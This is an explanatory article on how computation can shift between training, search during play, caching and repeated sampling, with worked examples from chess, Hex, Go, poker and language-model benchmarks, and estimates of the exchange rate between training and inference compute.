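# Trading inference compute against training compute, caching and precomputed results

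## Where the computation behind a decision happens

A computer program that chooses a move, an answer or an action can work it out on the spot, run a model trained months earlier, or look up a stored result. To some extent these methods can replace one another. For example, longer training can reduce the computation needed when a question arrives, and vice versa. The extent of this tradeoff matters to engineers, who pay for computation at both stages, to theorists who study decision-makers with limited resources, and to governments, some of which now base rules on the amount of computation used in training.

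### One position, four ways to answer it

In one chess endgame, White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White is to move. The right move is king to c6. Black's king can then move only to b8 or d8, and the queen mates on b7 or d7 respectively.

A program can find this by search, generating possible moves and comparing where they lead. White has 29 legal moves here. For each one, the program lists Black's replies, and for each reply, White's next moves. It then works backward, assuming that Black always picks the line worst for White and that White picks the best of what remains. Shannon described this procedure in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The program does all this work after the position appears, and it stores little beyond the rules and a way of scoring positions. Searching three half-moves ahead is enough in this example, but Shannon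 estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ variations from the start of a game, so practical programs stop at some depth and estimate who is ahead. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks as the strongest engine of its time, uses alpha-beta pruning, a form of search that skips lines that cannot change the choice of move.

A neural network can pick the move without looking ahead. It is a long series of multiplications and additions, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish 16 had first scored every legal move in those positions, producing 15.3 billion scores, which would take a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days.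 One version of the network chooses a move in a single pass. The version that reached grandmaster level against humans runs once per legal move, so 29 times here, and plays the move with the highest score. Nearly all the computation happens beforehand, in Stockfish's search and then in training, and only the parameters need to be stored. However, the network only approximates Stockfish and can misjudge a position.

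A lookup table, called a tablebase in chess endgames, holds the exact answer. Its builder starts from every position in which Black is already mated and works backward, first to the positions where White can mate in one move, then to those where Black cannot avoid moving into one of these, and so on until no new positions turn up. The builder does all this before the game and must store an entry for every position with the same pieces (fewer than 40,000 for king and queen against king), even those that never come up in play. During the game the program reads one entry.

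Alternatively, the program may have searched this position in an earlier game and saved the answer, king to c6. A store of such answers is a cache. Each position is searched only once, and storage grows only with the positions that have come up. If the black king is on d8 instead, the saved answer is useless. A program that recognises mirror images can reuse its saved answers a little more often, since without pawns a reflected position has the reflected answer.

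### Counting the work

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to produce a model. Inference compute, also called test-time or run-time compute, is the number used to run the trained model. These quantities differ so widely that researchers usually compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 1.5 orders is a factor of about 32.

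Most of the compute a language model uses can be estimated from N, its number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the usual estimates in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so this forward pass takes about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts its analysis from the resulting ratio, that a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use.

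Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The estimates give:

- training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- running, per token: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP

The developers also counted operation by operation and got 6.74 × 10²⁴ for training, about 7 percent more, which is close enough for most purposes. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives the same 6ND formula for counting training compute under the EU's AI Act and accepts a 30 percent margin of error.

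Two corrections to the 2N figure matter more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N should count only the active parameters, as in the *UberWeb* (2026) estimates for open models. The 2N figure also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the text before it, and the computation this takes grows with the length of that text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds about 4 percent to the computation per token for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus at 4,096 tokens of context, the length used in most of its training. At 65,536 tokens, the longest context the model supports, it adds about 60 percent.

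Training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and an algorithm then adjusts it toward the ones that scored well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for writing each token, another for evaluating it with a reference model, and the usual training compute. If both models have N parameters, that comes to 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N operations per token. The European Commission also counts the compute used for privately generated training text when it decides whether a model belongs in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. An operation is training compute if it helps to produce the model, even when the arithmetic is the same as in ordinary use.

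Training does not always end at release. For a later version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers continued training the existing models. This used an estimated 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with roughly 5 for the original runs.

### One answer and all the answers

"The cost of inference" can mean the cost of one answer or of every answer a model gives over its life, and the two differ enormously. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, write the lifetime total, leaving out attention, as 6ND plus 2N times the number of tokens the model processes in use. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus the amounts look like this, again without attention and without the cost of reading the question:

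| Task | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 500 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| An answer after long written reasoning | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| A hundred such answers to one question | 2 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| The training run | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Use that costs as much as the training run | 45 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

A short answer takes almost eleven orders of magnitude less compute than the training run, and even a hundred long attempts at one question take only a tiny fraction of it. But inference compute matches training compute after 45 trillion tokens, or 90 billion short answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would produce in three months. If every answer took 20,000 tokens, the service would reach that total in under three days. So a user with one important question can raise inference compute a thousandfold and still use little compared with training,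 while a company serving the public cannot. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60 percent of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, before long written reasoning became common.

N appears in both formulas, so developers can reduce the compute needed for every later token by training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute alone, a practice called overtraining. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *UberWeb*, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter of the training compute of the larger Apertus model, and producing each token takes about a ninth as much compute. The comparison only illustrates how training and inference compute change, because the two models differ in many other ways and may not be equal in quality.

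### Spending more at the moment of choice

In board games, the usual way to use more compute at inference is Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree of positions that can arise from the current one and extends it through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have scored well so far or that the program has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, estimates who is winning, and uses the estimate to update the average score of every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has explored most.

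Trained networks guide this process. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search concentrates on a few promising ones. A value network estimates the outcome from a position, so the program does not have to play every line to the end. Doubling the simulations roughly doubles inference compute and does not change training compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues contrast Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that evaluated over a hundred million positions a second using hand-written rules, with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016. AlphaGo reached superhuman play in a more complex game while evaluating far fewer positions, because part of the computation had already been done in training its networks.

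Elo ratings measure the resulting strength. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91 percent. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess, was rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 when its policy network chose alone. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 98 percent against the version without it. Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable. For example, one 270-million-parameter network was rated 2299 against other programs on the chess site Lichess and 2895 against humans there.

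The simplest way to use more compute at inference with a language model is to have it generate more text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token takes another 2N operations, and because the model's earlier output is part of its input for the next token, later steps can use earlier results.

Repeated sampling instead uses the compute in parallel. The model answers the same question k times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds one time in twenty has about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer in fifty tries. This formula applies to a single question; across a whole test, p varies by question, and more sampling doesn't help where p is zero.

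Someone also has to find the correct answer among the fifty. For some tasks, a proof checker or a set of software tests can do that with little computation. For others, developers take a majority vote or have a second model choose, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that the gains from such methods tend to level off while pass@k keeps rising. A high pass@k may therefore overstate how often a user will get a correct answer.

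Researchers compare these methods with longer training by finding the pairs of training and inference compute that give the same performance. These pairs form an equal-performance curve. The exchange rate along the curve is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

### Agents for whom thinking costs something

Theories of rational choice mostly leave out the computation behind a decision. In the standard model, an agent repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. The agent is in effect a rule that maps each history of observations to an action, and applying the rule takes no time or resources. Shannon remarked on the "unlimited intellect assumed in the theory of games" and described a chess game between two players who had it. They draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, then either one resigns or they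 agree to a draw.

In that model, the four chess programs are the same agent for the endgame position because they all play king to c6. They differ once computing takes time and resources. With too little time on the clock, the searching program may not finish, while the program with the tablebase gets its move from a single read. Search still works if the disk is too small for the tablebase, or if the position isn't stored in the cache or the tablebase, in which case neither can supply a move.

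Deliberation, the computation used to make a choice, is a physical event that occupies a machine for a while and uses electricity. It can also happen earlier or on somebody else's machine, and its results can be available as parameters, table entries or a note when the choice is made.

The effect of any limit on computation is hard to predict, because the people under it can try to move the work to a stage that the limit does not reach. A chess clock restricts thinking during the game but not preparation beforehand. The AI Act attaches duties to models above a certain level of training compute, but a developer below that level can still let a model search or reason for longer on each question. The effect of the limit depends on how much of the result they can keep by moving the work.

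## Search against training in board games

Board games make it fairly easy to measure how much strength a program keeps when compute shifts between training and play. Researchers train many programs, vary how much each one searches before it moves, and count the wins. Most published results vary only the search or only the training, but Andy Jones varied both for the game of Hex.

### The shape of the trade

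The trade-off can be plotted on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per move on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each point is a program with a given search setting, rated by its matches against other programs. An equal-performance curve connects points with the same rating. It slopes downward because a program with more training needs less search to play equally well.

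The exchange rate is the steepness of that line. If the line is straight and the exchange rate is r, then training compute T and inference compute I satisfy

I × Tʳ = constant.

A developer who cuts training by a factor of ten has to search about three times as much to make up for it at r = 0.5, and ten times as much at r = 1. At r = 2, the developer has to search a hundred times as much, which makes search a poor substitute for training.

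The rate r can also be calculated from two simpler measurements. If a program gains a rating points from each tenfold increase in training and b points from each tenfold increase in search, then r = a/b. Testing one trained program at several search settings measures only b. Those tests all lie on one vertical line on the chart, so they show that search helps but not how much training it replaces.

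### Jones's Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, so the game runs very fast on a graphics card, and larger boards make it harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of search. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, which took about 500 GPU-hours, very little for a study of this kind.

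Each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games, with each snapshot playing each colour in half of them. Jones anchored the Elo ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Perfect play is rated zero and weaker play is negative, down to around −2,000 for random moves on the 9×9 board. The best snapshots won as often as they lost against MoHex.

During training, each network's rating stays near random play for a while, then climbs, then levels off. Jones took the best rating any network reached at each level of training compute. Between random and perfect play, this best rating rises by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. By the Elo formula, a program with twice its opponent's training compute should win about 70 percent of the time, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for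 perfect play by seven.

In these first experiments, every program used a search tree of 64 nodes, or positions, in both training and play. Jones then had snapshots trained on the 9×9 board play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. When training compute was plotted against test-time compute on logarithmic scales, the lines of equal rating were straight. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, down to a floor of a single node.

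Since 15 is about 10 to the power 1.18, the exchange rate is about 1.18 orders of magnitude of search per order of magnitude of training. A hundred times the training cuts the search needed by a factor of 15 × 15 = 225. Suppose a program needs 450 nodes to reach some rating, and its network stays the same size, so that the number of nodes tracks inference compute. It needs 30 nodes with ten times the training and 2 with a hundred times. The full range Jones tested, from 1 node to 512, is equivalent to about a 200-fold change in training.

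These are proportions, and the absolute amounts of training and search compute differ greatly. Jones capped training on the 9×9 board at 10¹⁷ FLOP. A network with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play there, and by Jones's count evaluating a position takes about 500,000 operations, so a 64-node search takes roughly 3 × 10⁷. Cutting training from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁶ FLOP saves 9 × 10¹⁶. Searching 15 times as much to compensate adds about 4.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per move, so the program could make some 200 million moves before the extra search used up the saving.

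### Where the curve ends

In the 450-node example, a thousand times the original training would reduce the required search to about an eighth of a node, which is impossible because the program needs at least one network evaluation, or one node, to choose a move. Once the search is down to one node, more training can still make the program stronger, but it can't reduce the inference compute needed for the same strength. The only way to reduce that further is to use a smaller network, which needs less compute per evaluation.

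Perfect play also ends the trade between training and search. It has a rating of zero, the highest possible, so once a program reaches it, more training or search adds nothing. Every larger combination of the two has the same rating, so the equal-rating curve becomes a region of the chart. Just below perfect play, the gains from training and search both shrink toward zero, which makes their ratio hard to measure.

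Very little training is a problem too, because the network then guides the search badly. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built poker programs, made this point in Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, saying that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it. In principle, a program that searched every line to the end would need no training, but on a large board that would take far more compute than is realistic. Jones's straight lines stop at 512 nodes, so they don't cover searches of that size.

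### Why the rate is close to one

The result surprised Jones, who had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute and did not expect one to substitute so easily for the other. Jones's explanation is that search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across the whole distribution of positions.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce an exchange rate near 1. Suppose training spreads its compute evenly over a hundred million kinds of position. Each kind gets a hundred-millionth of the total, and a search that spends a similar amount on the current position might help as much. If training compute grows tenfold, so does each kind's share, and the search has to grow about tenfold to match it. The exchange rate is therefore near 1 even though training uses far more compute in total than the search. In real training,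 compute doesn't divide so neatly, because what a network learns from one position carries over to others. Jones offered the explanation as an afterthought and did not test it, and it doesn't explain why the factor is 15 instead of 10 or 30.

Jones also noticed that the win rates resemble those in a simple game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. With n draws against m, every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, roughly as in Hex. Jones suggests that each Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins.

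Jones treats the match as a coincidence until there is more evidence, which seems right because many other processes could produce the same win rate. The toy model also has only one kind of compute, so it cannot explain the exchange rate between two kinds. The fit is loose even for Hex, where the toy model implies 400 rating points per tenfold increase in compute and Jones measured 500.

The toy model fits other games worse. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. In their analysis, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two programs' training compute raised to some power. That power is 1 in the toy model and about 1.3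 in Jones's Hex data. For both Connect Four and Pentago it is 0.55, so a program with twice the compute wins only 59 percent of the time, and a tenfold increase adds 220 Elo points. Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex differs so much. The cause could be the game itself, or the fact that Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks while they varied only the width.

These results give the gain from training, a, but not the gain from search during play, b, so they aren't enough to calculate an exchange rate. If search helped as much in Connect Four as in Hex, the exchange rate there would be about 0.5, less than half Jones's figure, but that is a guess, because the scaling laws don't include b.

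Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows with training compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. Each node searched during play then takes about four times as much arithmetic. Two programs that both search 64 nodes may therefore use quite different amounts of inference compute, so anyone measuring an exchange rate between training and inference compute has to count operations as well as nodes.

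### Go: one network with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, the final version had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, the same network playing its highest-probability move had a rating of 3,055.

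Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that a gap of 2,130 points would give the version without search about one point in every 200,000 games. In an earlier run with a smaller network, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds probably allowed between 10,000 and 20,000. The average gain would then be around 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in search.

Both ratings belong to one trained network, so they measure b but not a. To find the exchange rate, someone would have to train a network until it reached 5,185 without search, or measure how much less training would have been enough with more search. In the same tournament, AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 while searching on 176 GPUs, close to the newer network's 3,055 without search. This suggests a trade between training and search, but the two programs also differ in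 network design and training method, and better methods may account for much of the apparent trade.

### Poker and the factor of 100,000

The largest figure in this literature comes from poker. In the TED talk *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Brown (2024) said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In VoiceTube's transcript, Brown then repeats the claim as scaling "the size of the model and the training by 100,000x". It is unclear whether total training compute would grow by five orders of magnitude or ten.

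Brown's earlier program had played almost a trillion hands in training and then took about 10 milliseconds per decision, regardless of difficulty. Increasing that to 20 seconds is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. If the increase replaces five orders of magnitude of training, each order of training takes about 0.66 orders of search to replace. If it replaces ten, the ratio is about 0.33. Either ratio would make search a much more efficient substitute for training than it is in Hex. But seconds are only a rough proxy for FLOP, the 20 seconds apply to a hand while the 10 milliseconds apply to a single decision, and a single jump is weak evidence for the slope of a curve.

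In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, credits a chart of poker scaling to Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. The programs in that paper first compute a strategy for a simplified version of the game, which groups similar card situations into "buckets" and treats each bucket as a single situation. More buckets mean a finer strategy and more work in advance. During play, the program solves the rest of the current hand again in more detail. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to a perfectly chosen opponent compared with optimal play, in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. These are their results for three reduced forms of Texas hold'em, with the solving method that generally did best:

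| Game | Buckets | Advance strategy only | With solving during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.9 |
| | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| | 2,000 | 165.2 | 37.2 |
| | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, a 200-bucket strategy with solving during play is almost as good as a 30,000-bucket strategy without it, so solving replaces a roughly 150-fold increase in buckets. In the large flop game, it replaces a roughly 15-fold increase, since 2,000 buckets with solving slightly beat 30,000 without. In the turn game, the 200-bucket program with solving is a third as exploitable as the 20,000-bucket program without it, and the table lists no program without solving that does as well.

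If the turn game's trend continued in a straight line on logarithmic scales, the advance strategy would need between 100,000 and 200,000 times as many buckets to catch up, which is similar to the number in Brown's talk. That would mean around 36 million buckets, but the turn has only about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets. With one bucket per situation, the grouping would lose no information, so the trend would have to break before long.

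The number of buckets measures how detailed the stored strategy is, not how many FLOP went into training, and the table omits the compute used for solving. So the results show that computing during play can make up for a much coarser strategy, but not how much training compute it replaces. The gain also varies a great deal between nearly identical versions of the game.

In poker, more computation during play can also make a program worse. The best move in chess depends only on the position and what can follow, but in poker it can also depend on what the opponent would have gained by acting differently earlier. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads or losing $0.50 if it landed tails, or can let the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is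 right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The second player does best to guess heads a quarter of the time. If the two sale values are swapped, the best frequency becomes three-quarters, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

A solver that doesn't account for this can produce an exploitable strategy. The simplest method assumes that both players have followed the advance strategy so far. It often worked well, but with 30,000 buckets in the large flop game it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. The safer methods avoid this by using values from the advance strategy for the choices the opponent passed up, so their results during play depend on the quality of that strategy.

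### Chess in 2026

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost about $43 to rent. Braun then tested the finished network against versions of Stockfish 13 with known ratings, using search budgets that spanned five orders of magnitude.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
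|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The step from 100 to 1,000 searches is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in Hex training. The last tenfold increase in search is worth less than a third of that. Some of the drop may come from the setup, since the program explored several lines at once at the two largest budgets, which can make each search a little less useful. Still, if b falls from 469 to 137 while the gain from training stays the same, the exchange rate more than triples, and a developer who trains less at that end of the scale needs far more search to compensate. Jones's straight lines over the first 512 nodes are therefore a poor guide to results at 100,000.

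Gains from training can also run out. When Braun kept training, progress levelled off at similar points whether the program used 64 or 400 searches per move. Braun expects more of the same training to add perhaps tens of points. Closing the gap of roughly 400 points to the strongest Stockfish 13 settings would probably take changes such as a much larger network or more search during training, Braun thinks. Once a network reaches such a plateau, extra training replaces almost no search. Jones's curves avoid this problem by taking the best result across many network sizes.

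Braun also trained smaller networks on a larger one's data and gave them extra search. One of them was 13.2 times smaller than its teacher and trailed it by 291 points when both used 64 searches. In the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network could do 186, but it still trailed by 166 points. It matched the teacher at 850 searches, when both were doing about the same amount of network arithmetic. This trades network size against number of searches, both of which are part of inference compute. The small network also learned from games that the larger system had already used compute to generate, so its low compute per search does not mean that training it from scratch took little compute.

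Another small network trailed the teacher by 176 points when each used 25 searches and by 258 when each used 250, so deeper search helped the stronger network more. Training can therefore replace search and also make it more valuable. When both happen, the amount of search that a given amount of training replaces depends on how much training and search the program starts with.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) presents KLENT, a method that trains without search. KLENT learns to score each possible move directly, whereas AlphaZero uses a tree search to compute the scores. Across five board games, KLENT needed 75 million simulated game steps to win half its games against a set of reference opponents, compared with 300 million for Gumbel AlphaZero, the best search-based method tested. Neither program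 searched during these test games.

Ota and colleagues then gave every program, including the opponents, 800 simulations per move. After equal training, measured in simulated steps, KLENT won 77 percent of its games on average and Gumbel AlphaZero 54 percent. In Hex the figures were 98 and 47 percent. A network trained without search can therefore still make good use of it later. The experiment also shows that a better training method can move the whole equal-performance curve, reducing the training needed for a given strength without more search. It does not give an exchange rate between training and search, because it compares training methods at fixed search budgets.

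## Sampling and reasoning against training in language models

Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex by training about 200 networks. Training that many large language models would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the trade-off from a few models or from published test scores. Most of these estimates find that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes between half an order and two orders of magnitude more inference compute. This substitution works only over a limited range, and it fails on questions that the less-trained model almost never gets right.

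### The 2023 survey

Villalobos and Atkinson gathered the early evidence in 2023. For each technique, they estimated the longest stretch of the equal-performance curve on which the trade still made sense, meaning a marginal exchange rate better than 6 to 1. Epoch AI reprints their figures, which are in orders of magnitude. The last column gives the average exchange rate, which is the inference span divided by the training span.

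| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

They gave no span for chain of thought, because models at the time either used it or didn't, and nobody could vary the amount smoothly.

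When answers are easy to check, a developer can usefully sample up to a million times as much and make do with a thousandth of the training compute. When they are hard to check, the gains run out after about 28 times as much sampling, which replaces only a factor of ten in training compute. The exchange rate is worse with easy checking, at 2 orders of magnitude of sampling for each order of magnitude of training compute saved, compared with 1.45 for hard checking. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to be easy to check, though they mentioned hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

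Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar figure, with each order of magnitude of inference compute replacing half an order to one order of pretraining compute, or one to two orders of inference for each order of pretraining. This is not independent support, since it draws on the same survey and on Jones's Hex results.

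### Why a cheap check matters

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. By the pass@k formula, 3,000 tries have a 95 percent chance of including a correct answer. If a proof checker accepts correct answers and nothing else, the user gets a correct answer 95 percent of the time.

If the checker also accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, about 3 correct and 30 wrong answers out of the 3,000 pass, so a random pick from those that pass is correct about 9 percent of the time. Three million tries would give the same 9 percent, because the numbers of correct and wrong answers that pass grow in proportion. A majority vote does no better here, because it fails if any single wrong answer comes up more often than once in 1,000 tries.

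When a system keeps the highest-scoring answer, generating more answers can also lower accuracy, because the system is more likely to find one that scores well only because of a scoring error (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*). Checking answers takes compute too. Some selection methods compare every answer with every other, which for 3,000 answers means about nine million comparisons. Hariri and colleagues therefore count generation and evaluation separately and object to reporting a single "budget".

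The pass@k formula can also be used to compare sampling with training. When the chance of success p is small, pass@k depends almost entirely on k × p. If ten times the training raises p from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, then 100 tries succeed about as often as 3,000 tries by the less-trained model. The exchange rate is then about 1.5 orders of magnitude of sampling per order of magnitude of training, or less if the less-trained model is also smaller and each of its tries takes less compute.

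Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on eight kinds of problem in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* and found that sampling with a perfect checker helped on all eight. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o averaged 48.1 percent. When a perfect checker picked the best of five answers, it reached 74.2 percent, close to the 77.7 percent average of the best model trained for long reasoning. But GPQA questions have four options each, so five independent random guesses would include the correct one 76 percent of the time. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that sampling can replace training for long reasoning.

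Taking the best of several attempts helps much less in 3SAT, where the model has to find values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. GPT-4o's score rose from 13.0 percent to 35.1 percent when the best of five attempts counted, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 96.1 percent.

### A small model against one fourteen times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared extra inference with extra training directly. They ran Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. They trained one version of the model to revise its own wrong answers. They also trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and can guide a search.

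Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then looked for the best way to use inference compute in each group. On easy problems, the model did best by revising its answer repeatedly, since its first attempt was usually close. On harder ones, it did better with a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty beat ordinary best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, with as little as a quarter of the compute (for example, 64 samples instead of 256). They did not include the 2,048 attempts used to sort each problem in the compute total.

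They then compared this model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Suppose the small model takes X operations to train and Y to run over its lifetime. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, takes M(X + Y). If the small model can use the same total, it can multiply its inference compute by k, where

X + kY = M(X + Y), so k = M + (M − 1) × X/Y.

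The answer depends on R, the number of tokens the model will produce in use for each token of training data. Since a token takes three times as much compute in training as in use, X/Y is 3/R. With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give:

| R | Inference compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

With little expected use (R = 0.16), the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems and sometimes on harder ones. With heavy use (R = 22), it kept its advantage only on easy problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute.

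These results also put an upper limit on the exchange rate. The larger model uses 14 times as much compute per answer as the small one, so 258 times the small model's usual amount is only about 18 times the larger model's. Where the small model does better at that level, 1.26 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute have replaced 1.15 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the exchange rate is at most 1.1. On easy problems the small model does better even at R = 22, where it uses almost the same compute per question as the larger model, so the smaller training run needs almost no extra inference compute. On the hardest problems there is no useful exchange rate, because the small model doesn't match the larger one at any level tested.

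"Hard" here means hard for this model, so the last result is close to what the pass@k formula predicts when p is near zero. A better-trained model would find some of the same problems easy. In this comparison, the larger model also gets only one attempt and no search, and all the extra training compute goes into parameters. A developer could instead use some of that compute to train on more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that smaller, overtrained models are better when the developer plans to sample repeatedly.

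Later work compared models that differed more in size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, after the researchers tuned the smaller model's search. The best search method varied with the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. The process reward model also has to be trained and run, so the 405-to-1 ratio overstates how much training the small system avoids.

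### Estimating the rate from public test scores

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used public test results for many models, the number of tokens each model wrote, and estimates of each model's training compute. It sorted the models into bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, divided each band by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

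On GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70 percent using 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude takes roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson.

However, 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while an increase of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. The difference in training compute is also uncertain, because models in two bands that start one order apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders. That uncertainty alone allows an exchange rate between 0.8 and 2.3.

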